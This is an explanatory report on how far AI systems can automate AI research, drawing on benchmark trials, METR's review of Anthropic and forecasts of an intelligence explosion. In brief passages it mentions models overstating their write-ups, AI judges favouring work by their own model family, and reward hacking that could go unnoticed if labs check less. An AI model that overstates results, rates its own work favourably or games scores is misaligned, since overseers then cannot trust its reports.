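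In both trials, an agent can raise its score either by programming better or by choosing better experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates these skills. The model under test, called the Researcher, only describes experiments and interprets the results. A second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on one H100 GPU and reports back. The Researcher can see how each result scores on one dataset, but its final score comes from another that it never sees. A run ends after 40 hours of GPU time or 120 hours of elapsed time.

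Jaffe and Sherburn keep the eight tasks secret so that no model can train on them, but they published another task that they had decided not to use. In it, the Researcher has to choose 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about five billion in nine languages, and the score is a small model's average loss across the languages. The pool contains 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese but only 12 million of Zulu, and both languages count equally. Giving each language an equal share would mean repeating the Zulu text between four and five times. The Researcher has to find out whether that does more good than harm and how strictly to filter out spam and website menus, and decide how much GPU time to give each question.

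For comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The experts had the same limits and coding agent as the models, and could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. This is a demanding standard, because the models' scores are averaged over six attempts.

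The efficiency figure, or *compute multiplier*, compares how much GPU time the expert and the model needed to reach the same score. Two runs rarely end with the same score, so the calculation goes like this:

1. Take the final score of the weaker run.
2. Find how many GPU-hours the stronger run had used when it first reached that score.
3. Count the weaker run's whole budget, normally 40 hours, as the time it needed.
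4. Divide the expert's hours by the model's.

A model that reached the expert's final score after 20 hours has a multiplier of 40/20, or 2, while one that ended with a score the expert had reached after 4 hours has a multiplier of 4/40, or 0.1. Jaffe and Sherburn then take the geometric mean, first over a model's runs on each task and then over the tasks, so a 4 on one task and a 0.25 on another average to 1.

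The comparison fails when a model is much better or worse than the experts. The multiplier doesn't reflect how far a model exceeds the expert's best score, and it is the same for every model that ends below the expert's first submission. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare the newest models with Claude Opus 5.0 and convert the result into a multiplier. A model that needs half as much compute as Opus 5.0 gets twice Opus 5.0's multiplier.

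Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, at 2.3. The margin of error runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model is probably better than the best expert attempts, but the size of its lead is uncertain. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 0.03. The leading models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. The recent trend covers only about three doublings, and its margin of error runs from 1.7 to 5 months. An Opus 5.5 run cost $282, while an expert run cost $9,123 including salary.

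The models' final scores, measured as a share of the expert's improvement over a weak starting solution, show no such acceleration and have doubled every 14.6 months since 2023. The two trends are compatible because extra compute usually brings diminishing returns. If each doubling of GPU time added 0.1 to a run's score, a model that stayed 0.1 ahead of the expert would finish at 1.1 when the expert finished at 1. It would have matched the expert's final score after 20 hours, half the GPU time, so a result only 10% better would give a multiplier of 2. The multiplier matters most to a laboratory that is short of GPUs, and less to one that wants the best possible result whatever the cost.

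The models also handle noise less well than the experts. The strongest experts used their first experiment to measure how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single gain smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, which exposes it to the winner's curse, where the result that looks best probably owes some of its lead to luck.

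To look for new ideas, Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model with web access sort 540 of the final submissions into four classes: *tuned* (a known recipe with adjusted settings), *composed* (a new combination of published parts), *modified* (at least one published part with a changed structure) and *invented* (at least one part that does not exist in the literature). None of the 540 was classed as invented, and neither were about 1,600 other experiments from the most efficient runs. The experts' submissions were 20% tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified, so they didn't invent anything either. TasteVal therefore shows that its tasks reward skilful combination, but not that models are less inventive than people.

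One variant bears on Wu's point that much of research is defining the metric. For four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn told the model that a hidden score existed, but not how it worked, and took away the data it could have used to check its progress. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Both models built their own tests. Opus 5.0 often used public data that matched its guess about the hidden test, while Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, and results on that data often predicted the real score poorly. With only four tasks, neither fall is statistically significant. The experts did not attempt this version, so the multipliers may have fallen only because the tasks were harder for anyone.

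Jaffe and Sherburn designed the tasks to be easy to check, with scoring that usually takes less than ten minutes, and supplied the research problem each time. The 2.3 figure is therefore good evidence that AI can choose experiments well when it has a strict score and a small model to work on, but it is not evidence about whether AI can choose research problems well.

### Inventing a method

InnovationEval, by Owen and Bye at Epoch AI, also has a strict score, but it requires a new training method rather than an efficient search among known ones. Of two models that had never seen the human method, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved only 15% of its gain and Claude Fable 5 only 2%, despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. If the human method had raised a benchmark score from 40 to 60, GPT-5.6 Sol would have raised it to 43 and Claude Fable 5 to 40.4.

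Fable 5's result may not reflect the best that Anthropic's models could do. Kirgis and colleagues note that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research.

The models' overstated write-ups matter less when a laboratory can check a strict score instead. Without one, a supervisor might have to rely mostly on the write-up.

Two newer models did better but still didn't get the full gain. They already knew of the human method, so their improvement doesn't show whether newer models are more inventive. But they fell short even though they knew of the method, so some of the older models' shortfall may have come from poor execution rather than the lack of an idea.

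The human standard is also harder to meet than it looks. Owen and Bye could use the method as a standard only because it had worked, and researchers elsewhere presumably tried many that didn't. A single researcher with the same budget might also have achieved only a fraction of the gain. Having a group of human researchers attempt the same task would show how large that fraction is.

### Answering an open question

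Much research doesn't aim to improve any number. One way to test AI systems on such work is to submit their papers to a conference for blind review. At a 2025 workshop, one of three papers by a system called AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold. But acceptance depends heavily on luck. When the machine learning conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them. Developers can also submit many papers and report only the successes. If each weak paper had a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submitted ten would have a 65% chance of getting at least one accepted (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

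Kirgis and colleagues tried what they call a *shadow evaluation*. They gave an agent the central question of an unpublished paper, then asked the researchers who wrote the paper to grade the agent's answer as they would a conference submission. The researchers had spent months on the question, and the agent couldn't look up their findings.

The trial used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The first, from the UK AI Security Institute and others, was about how language models' personas are structured and how to control them. The second, from the University of Toronto and others, was about models that make predictions from tables of data, and how to detect when new data differ too much from what they have seen. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8. For each question, it had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs, GPU credits and full web access.

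The agent did all the engineering. It surveyed the literature, repaired crashed GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The organisers had to fix one bug in the software around the model. They also extended the deadline by a day and asked for more readable drafts. Before the trial, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about engineering expected the agent to get stuck in a loop of errors.

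The authors rejected both papers, giving the first 2 out of 6 and the second 1. David Africa, who graded the paper on personas, found the experiments bizarre and apparently chosen after the fact. Africa also thought that the personality traits looked hand-picked, one measure was possibly circular, and the training data were small, with little justification. Viet Nguyen, who graded the other paper, said the agent made "a huge leap" when it tried a few signals from inside the model without success and concluded that no such signal could work. Both graders found the writing so dense that it was hard to tell what mattered.

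The logs show that both projects went wrong because the agent narrowed its options too early. In the first, it had planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after five hours, when a quick test gave some positive results. In the second, it rejected six approaches within 14 hours based on small experiments and never tried a different kind of solution, although 110 hours remained. Both times it started with its most ambitious idea, so rejecting ideas too quickly left it with the weakest. It also left more than half of its $3,000 budget unspent in each project.

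The agent could send drafts to a second copy of the model, which acted as a referee and saw only the paper. In about fifteen rounds of revision, this referee never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the faults that the human graders later found. But it listed the serious faults among many minor ones. The agent responded by adding caveats and narrowing its claims instead of designing a better experiment. Better AI referees might help, but the trial can't show whether this one could recognise good work, because both papers were bad and a referee that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

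Some of the results were better than the grades suggest. Both graders thought the agent's first hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own early ideas. Kirgis and colleagues also found no significant reward hacking. The agent dropped attractive claims when its experiments didn't support them.

Kirgis and colleagues also gave the question about tables to GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own agent software, to check whether the problems came from the model or its software. GPT-5.6 Sol found a dataset with real changes in the data, whereas Opus had relied almost entirely on artificial changes. But it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had little left to test the best one properly. It produced another underpowered study with no new contribution.

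Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work and had already answered the question in their own way, so they may have been harder to please. Kirgis and colleagues also point out that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. The task required a paper and gave the agent no way to report failure, which may have pushed it towards sweeping negative conclusions. These problems could explain a borderline rejection, but they are unlikely to explain the two lowest grades on the scale, given with such specific complaints.

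### Inside the laboratories

In each of these trials, an AI system does a whole task. In a laboratory, AI may speed up research by helping people with their own projects, long before it can do whole tasks itself.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

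The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's benchmark index. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (margin of error 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. This may be because the index understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would exaggerate the later growth, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The estimate also depends on models that the public can't use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the results for public models alone would fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate.

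METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though this is a very uncertain guess. By that estimate, if progress is now twice as fast as before, it would be about 1.2 times as fast without AI's help. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. METR thinks other causes played a larger part in late 2025.

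The finding of a speed-up doesn't conflict with the rejected papers. Globaia, summarising METR's work, explains that the speed-up comes mainly from AI assisting researchers, and that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though researchers describe "signs of life". Progress is also measured with a set of benchmarks, so a laboratory could raise its scores twice as fast without getting any faster at the kind of work that Africa and Nguyen graded.

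Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it did so to protect information that could help other developers. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement of it. METR accepted no payment for the work, as Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, so it had no direct financial reason to please Anthropic.

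The outside check changed what the public knew. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, and Anthropic thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thinks those models may already have crossed the company's threshold for an early warning.

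In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

A serious weakness of this estimate is that Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings. Ding and colleagues reported that AI judges tend to favour their own work, and a rater from the same family as Claude might say Claude led a project when a person would say it only assisted. The sharp rise could also exaggerate the change, because if a rater has to decide whether Claude or a person led a piece of work, a modest improvement could change the rating of many borderline cases at once. And because the estimate is a share of all work, a routine project counts as much as a decision about the next large training run unless someone weights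 the projects by importance.

Small differences in definition have large effects on such numbers. According to The Decoder, Anthropic said in June that people made only a single-digit percentage of decisions about direction. That seems to give AI a much larger role than the figure from two months later, which had AI leading a quarter of the work. Both figures may be right if the first counts every small choice about what to do next and the second counts who set the overall course.

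Other internal measures have similar problems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold increase in code per engineer, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier risk report and found that Anthropic's staff survey was weak evidence because of its size, its framing and the difficulty people have in judging how much AI helps them.

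OpenAI's best-known example involves post-training, which has many benchmarks to guide it. Kirgis and colleagues recount that in July, OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model, Luna, and saved researchers several weeks. They found no mention of this in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the long technical document that OpenAI published with the models. The system card places all the GPT-5.6 models below OpenAI's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

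### Checkability, length or novelty

Claude Opus 4.8 came close to the best experts on TasteVal, with a multiplier of 0.84, but it also produced two papers that experts rejected outright. Since the same model did both, the difference in results must come largely from the tasks. The table also includes *TASTE*, in which models compare research proposals.

| Trial | How graders judge the result | Scale of the work | Needs a new idea | Best result |
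|---|---|---|---|---|
| TasteVal | Automatic score | Up to five days | No | 2.3 times the best experts' efficiency |
| InnovationEval | Automatic score | Thousands of dollars of experiments | Yes | 15% of the human gain, without prior knowledge |
| *TASTE* | Agreement with experts | One comparison | No | Barely above chance |
| Shadow evaluations | Experts' reviews | Six days | Yes | Both papers rejected |

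The time agents were given explains little about their results. TasteVal's 120-hour limit was also the original deadline in the shadow evaluations, where the most damaging decisions came within the first 14 hours. Models also do badly on *TASTE*, where each judgement takes very little time. The amount of human work a project requires may matter more. At the $119 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn assume for salaries, an expert run on TasteVal took at most 77 hours, whereas the research in the two papers took months. Projects of that size may require skills that shorter ones don't, such as keeping track of a budget and remembering instructions, and the agent was poor at both.

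Checkability fits more of the results. On TasteVal, a model can see from its score when an idea has failed and when a new one is better. In the shadow evaluations, the agent had to judge for itself whether a small negative experiment was conclusive, and it repeatedly got this wrong. The contrast between TasteVal and *TASTE* also supports this explanation, since both test judgement about experiments, but only in TasteVal can the model run them and see a score. However, the experts behind *TASTE* may also be wrong about which proposals would succeed.

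InnovationEval is the main evidence that being able to score a task isn't enough for AI to master it. It is scored automatically, and models still fell far short. Either they couldn't come up with the new idea they needed, or they had good ideas and couldn't make them work. The shadow evaluations give some support to the second explanation, because the agent's early hypotheses resembled those of the human authors.

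To separate the three explanations, researchers could vary one factor at a time within the same set of research questions. The question about tables would work well. Its authors could turn it into a scored task by measuring how many real changes in withheld data a detector catches, at a fixed rate of false alarms. Each agent's version of the task would then depend on three choices:

- Checkability: the agent can see this score during the project, or gets only the question.
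- Novelty: the agent gets a paragraph that explains the main idea behind the authors' solution, or has to find an idea itself.
- Length: the agent starts with the data collected and the standard methods already running, or starts from nothing.

That makes eight versions of each question. Human experts would have to attempt the same versions, because a hidden score makes research harder for people too. The graders would measure every detector on the withheld data without knowing who had made it. If showing the score closed most of the gap between agents and experts, checkability would be the best explanation. If the paragraph closed it, the agents had lacked the idea. If neither helped until the preparatory work was done, the length of the task would be the most likely cause. The factors might also interact: if an agent needs a score to recognise that an unfamiliar idea is working, showing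 the score would help most on the versions without the paragraph.

With ten questions and three experts for each version, such a trial would require 240 expert runs and cost about $2.2 million at TasteVal's rate. Six runs by one model on every version would add only about $135,000. Finding the experts might be harder than finding the money, because nobody can attempt the same question twice with a fresh mind. Researchers could first run the models alone to learn what helps the models most, but they would still need the experts to find out whether a missing score holds AI systems back more than it holds back people.

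## What the argument implies for forecasts of automated AI research

Suppose a research project takes 100 days: 80 on work that AI can do because it has a usable score, and 20 on work that only people can do. If AI does its part ten times as fast, the project takes 8 + 20 = 28 days, so it goes about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its part instantly, the other 20 days would remain, so the project could never go more than five times as fast. In general, if AI speeds up a share f of the work by a factor s and the rest is unchanged, the whole speeds up by

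1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to work out how much a faster component speeds up a whole system.

| Share that AI speeds up (f) | s = 2 | s = 10 | s = 100 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 1.9 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 2.0 | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

Each of the argument's premises affects one of these numbers. If AI masters scored tasks, s is large. f increases with the share of research that can be scored, and increases further if skill carries over to unscored work. With f at 80%, raising s from 10 to 100 increases the speed-up only from 3.6 to 4.8, while keeping s at 10 and raising f to 95% increases it to 6.9. So once AI is fast at scored work, a forecast depends mostly on the second and third premises, which determine f.

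The formula also gives the share of work that AI must be speeding up to produce a given overall speed-up. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) infers from METR's measured speed-up at Anthropic that AI is making the company's progress about 1.7 times as fast. For that, AI would have to be speeding up at least 41% of the work (1 − 1/1.7), or 62% if it makes that work three times as fast. These percentages are only rough, because METR measured progress mainly by benchmark scores and the formula is about time. If AI chose experiments badly, for example, a laboratory could save a lot of time per experiment and still learn less.

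### When one kind of work can replace another

The formula assumes that the parts can't replace one another, so the 20 days of human work remain however much scored work AI does. But sometimes one part can replace another. For example, a laboratory that can't judge which of ten ideas is best can test all ten, if the tests are cheap enough.

Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models this with a parameter θ, which is lower when the parts are harder to replace. If a laboratory divides its resources among tasks as before, the overall speed-up is

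((1 − f) + f × s^θ)^(1/θ)

At θ = −1 this is Amdahl's law, and the example gives 3.6. As θ approaches 0, the result approaches 6.3. At θ = 1, where one kind of work replaces another perfectly, it is 8.2. In the last two cases there is no upper limit, because enough scored work can make up for any shortage of the other kind. Jones cites estimates of θ from hundreds of scientific and technical fields. All were below zero, and the median was about −1. Those estimates come from differences between the people on research teams, so they are indirect evidence about AI.

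Jones's full model also lets a laboratory move its budget. Once AI does 80% of the work for free, the money once spent on that work can go to the remaining 20%. Five times as many people could then do the remaining work in a fifth of the time, which raises the limit on the speedup from 5 to 25. Jones assumes that machines already receive a third of research spending. With θ = −1, progress per dollar can then speed up by a factor of at most 1/(⅔ρ)², where ρ is the share of today's human tasks that people still do. This limit is 4 if AI takes over a quarter of those tasks and 225 if it takes over 90%.

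The figure of 225 holds only for work that more people can finish sooner. Five times as many managers won't settle the plan for the next large training run in a fifth of the time, so Amdahl's law is a better guide to such decisions.

In Jones's model, taking over more tasks also speeds up research more than getting better at a few. For research to go ten times as fast, AI has to take over about half of the tasks humans do today, however good it is at them. If it took over 60% of them, machines would have to become about 100 times as productive as they are now. At 80%, they would have to become only about ten times as productive.

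### How the share could change

So far f has been held constant, but most of the disagreement is about how it will change. CSET found that participants at the workshop behind its report often talked past each other because they had different models of that change in mind, and the report describes four of these models.

In the *explosion* model, f rises towards 100% and each improvement speeds up the next. If one generation of AI takes 12 months to develop and each later one takes half as long as the one before, all the later generations together take only another 12 months (6 + 3 + 1.5 + …). In the *fizzle* model, f also rises, but research yields too little to sustain the acceleration. If each generation needed three times as much research as the last but research speed only doubled each time, development times would grow from 12 months to 18 and then 27.

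In the *Amdahl's law* model, f gets stuck because AI never learns to do some of the work, such as devising whole research programmes. In the *expanding pie* model, AI keeps taking over tasks, but researchers keep finding that further progress needs new kinds of work that AI can't do yet. Progress may be very fast, but people remain central to it. This model fits well with Wu's objection that defining the next metric becomes a larger part of the job once AI can improve any metric.

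Epoch AI suggests using its list of research tasks to track the share that AI has automated, which would come close to measuring f. But some human tasks may disappear, since AI systems might not need to write memos to one another, and new tasks may appear. A list based on how people work today could therefore make the estimate of f too high or too low.

### Benchmarks plus gaps

Forecasters can turn the premises into a date by predicting when AI will master a research benchmark, then adding time for everything the benchmark leaves out. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) did this in *Timelines Forecast* for *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress. They forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do all the coding in AI research 30 times as fast as a company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 such agents for every human engineer, using 5% of its computing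 power. A superhuman coder doesn't have to be able to choose which experiments to run.

Their method has three steps:

1. Predict when AI will saturate RE-Bench, a set of AI engineering tasks with automatic scores. Lifland and Jurkovic set the mark at roughly what the best human could achieve in eight hours per task. A curve fitted to past results reached it in 2026.
2. List the differences between those tasks and real work, and estimate how many months of progress, at the 2024 pace, AI would need to overcome each one.
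3. Add up the months, then shorten the total to allow for AI speeding up progress along the way.

The table gives the median estimates in months, including those from FutureSearch forecasters, and the premise that each gap calls into question. Each row includes the requirements of the rows above it.

| Gap | What AI must be able to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch | Premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
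| Time horizon | Month-long coding projects, with tests supplied | 18 | 16 | 12.7 | AI masters scored tasks |
| Engineering complexity | Changes to files totalling over 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 | AI masters scored tasks |
| Feedback loops | Work from a vague description, without tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 | Skill carries over |
| Parallel projects | Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 | Skill carries over |
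| Specialization | An AI company's actual projects | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 | Skill carries over |
| Cost and speed | Enough cheap, fast agents to meet the definition | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 | None |
| Other gaps | Whatever the list leaves out | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 | Research has a score |

The last match is only approximate. The allowance for other gaps covers the main doubt about the second premise, that scored tasks may miss part of the job. The feedback gap also depends partly on that premise, because it would shrink if real projects came with good tests.

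The forecasters differ most on the feedback gap. FutureSearch noted that agents working on RE-Bench checked their score 25 to 37 times an hour, while human experts checked it 3.4 times, so agents may lose more when there is no score. Jurkovic measured how far models lagged on the messier of METR's tasks. Models' best success rate on messy tasks shorter than an hour was one they had passed 15 months earlier on cleaner tasks. On longer tasks, the lag was seven months. Lifland's 80% range for the feedback gap runs from 0.8 to 45 months, and the upper figure is more than Lifland's other six medians combined. Someone who doubts that skill carries over to unscored tasks can therefore use the same method and get a much later date.

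The medians add up to about 43 months for Lifland, 33 for Jurkovic and 75 for FutureSearch. The simulations, which also accounted for AI's help and the date of saturation, gave median arrival years of 2028, 2027 and 2032 respectively. The forecasters then adjusted these to 2030, 2028 and 2033 to reflect considerations outside the model. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast* endorses the method, even though FutureSearch's median of November 2033 is years later than the scenario's date.

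Forecasts also depend heavily on the assumed speedup from AI along the way. Lifland and Jurkovic later found an error in their code. In their example, AI should have made progress 1.87 times as fast by the halfway point, but the code made it 3.06 times as fast. The error made the median forecast about nine months earlier, a bigger shift than Lifland's estimate for the feedback gap.

*Comments on AI 2027*, a discussion on LessWrong, raises the more basic objection that people are bad at guessing which abilities a job requires, so they discover more gaps once AI has crossed the first ones. This is the expanding pie model applied to forecasting. One participant replies that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from superhuman coding than RE-Bench is, but concedes that people once thought chess would require general intelligence. The allowance for other gaps is meant to cover such surprises,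 but nobody has data on how large it should be.

### From benchmarks to measured speed-ups

By August 2026 the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, was giving most weight to a method based on real work. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. They use this to forecast when AI will become an "automated coder", meaning that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

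The method assumes that the speed-up minus one grows exponentially. AI Futures Project reports that Kokotajlo estimates a present speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required speed-up of 20. The speed-up minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings. That is 21 months, so the speed-up would reach 20 around May 2028.

This method avoids guessing how benchmark skill carries over to a company's projects, because the speed-up is measured on those projects. But the measurements are poor. An Anthropic staff survey put the speed-up at 4x, while a METR study found 1.04x to 1.2x. METR thought its estimate was too low because people who found AI useful were less likely to take part. The method also covers only coding, one of the easiest parts of research to score.

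Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In November, the group also brought forward its dates for automating research because of METR's report. In August, even the group's fastest forecast had put the chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times that soon at less than 4%.

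### The forecasts and their premises

Forecasters use "automation" for several milestones. One is the automated coder. Another is the "superhuman AI researcher", which Lifland and colleagues define as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. A still later milestone is an AI system that outperforms top experts at nearly all mental work.

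| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Patel, November 2026 | AI as good as the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years |
| | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | Full automation of AI research | Slightly more likely than not in 2027 |
| | An intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
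| Greenblatt, August 2026 | Full automation of AI research | Around 2030 or 2031 |
| | AI better than people at every job | Around 2033 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | An intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| | "Full automation" | Median 2040 |

Patel accepts all three premises, mainly because of AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 AI solved a Millennium Prize problem. Patel expects AI's skill at answering well-defined questions to matter even more in AI research, where laboratories care more about methods that work than about theory. That expectation depends heavily on the second premise. If most of research is defining those questions, progress in mathematics is weak evidence of when AI will be able to define them.

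Kokotajlo's forecast requires skill to carry over within AI research, but not to every other kind of work at first. In the debate with Erdil that Patel hosted, he said that many limitations of current systems, such as the large amounts of data they need, would "melt away" once AI had automated the research. His forecast therefore relies on AI to make part of the third premise true. AI could do this by fixing any weakness that more research can fix, but it must first be able to do the research.

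Greenblatt accepts most of the second premise and expects skills to carry over well but not perfectly, which fits a date a few years later. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt estimated that models' time horizons were about 20 times as long on easily checked software tasks as on METR's tasks, after expecting a factor of about four. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, the horizons were a half to a third as long as on METR's. By these estimates, time horizons were 40 to 60 times as long on easily checked tasks as on everyday company work. In August, Greenblatt said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that full automation would probably lead to AI that beats people at every job within a year. The forecast predates METR's November report, which moved other forecasters towards earlier dates.

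Erdil's main disagreement with Kokotajlo is over whether AI systems can keep finding more efficient ways to use a fixed amount of computing power for long enough to cause an explosion. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak for high confidence. Erdil's later dates don't come from rejecting the first premise, since Erdil expects AI to be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam by the end of 2027, and games are among the easiest tasks to score. Patel's summary gives the 2040 median for "full automation" without specifying whether that means AI research or all work, so that date can't be compared directly with Kokotajlo's 2027.

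Most of these forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. Lifland and colleagues state this assumption, and they want companies to slow down.

### Why the same evidence supports different forecasts

Forecasters still disagree after METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Lifland and colleagues now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

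In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) initially endorsed METR's findings but came to think people were drawing too much from them. METR's report is evidence that AI is automating AI research, but it doesn't address the separate question of whether an automated researcher would soon lead to AI that outperforms experts in every field. People with later forecasts often think AI would still need data from outside AI research. CSET makes the same distinction, saying that a company might fully automate AI research and still have to collect data on medicine or manufacturing before its systems could do much in those fields.

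According to CSET's account of the workshop, new evidence settles little because each side can use its assumptions to explain away surprises. For example, when models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard in 2025, people who expected slow progress saw a sign of limited intelligence, while people who expected fast progress blamed the software around the models and predicted quick improvement. The two sides also disagree about what it means when AI automates more tasks. One side infers that the remaining tasks will be automated sooner. The other replies that AI has automated the tasks that were easiest to specify and score, so the next ones will be harder.

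Some observations would still favour one side. CSET recommends watching how quickly AI moves from engineering to running experiments, then to proposing ideas and setting direction. If each step took less time than the one before, that would support the forecasts for 2027. If researchers kept having to take on new kinds of work that AI couldn't do, that would support the expanding pie model. But evidence about the last steps may arrive only shortly before full automation.

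### What remains if every premise holds

If AI masters every task that can be scored, enough of AI research can be scored, and the skill carries over to the rest of the research, then AI systems could do AI research. Three things would still limit the pace of that research.

The first is *computing power for experiments*. Lifland and Jurkovic guessed that a 50% rise in researchers' productivity might speed up the discovery of better methods by only 15%, because researchers would still have to wait for computers to test their ideas. They attributed about half of AI progress to better methods and the rest to more computing power, so overall progress would be only 7 or 8% faster. METR had ruled out faster growth in computing power for *training* as a major cause of the acceleration at Anthropic, but Tadepalli argues that growth in computing power for experiments probably explains part of it.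 If Tadepalli is right, less of the speed-up is due to AI, and continuing it requires buying more computers. Choosing experiments better can ease the shortage, as TasteVal shows for small models, but can't remove it.

*Large training runs* also take time. If a run lasts 60 days and each one depends on the results of the last, a company can do only six a year, even if AI plans each one instantly. Smaller updates to a finished model are quicker. In August the AI Futures Project added to its model the training run a company needs before it can benefit from better methods, and very fast takeoffs became less likely. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, also gave a 25% chance that unknown delays would put at least six months between the automated coder and AI that matches top experts in nearly everything.

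The third is *checking*. Jones notes that laboratories add verification work where one mistake can ruin a result, and that AI and people may share this work. Suppose people spend 5% of a project's original time on checking and AI does everything else 100 times as fast. The project then goes 16.8 times as fast. If AI's work takes twice as long to check as people's did, because its mistakes are harder to spot, the speed-up falls to 9.1. AI that could reliably check its own work would remove most of this limit. However, Halstead thinks AI's reasoning and alignment may improve more slowly than its technical skill and eventually limit what it can do.

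METR observed no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns at Anthropic, according to Mowshowitz. But such a limit may have little effect until AI has taken over most of the other work. At a speed-up of 1.7 times, an upper limit of 5 times would be hard to tell from one of 100. Laboratories could also keep up their pace by checking less. CSET expects competition to push them to automate as fast as they can. If they check less, they might discover false results and reward hacking only after building later models on them.
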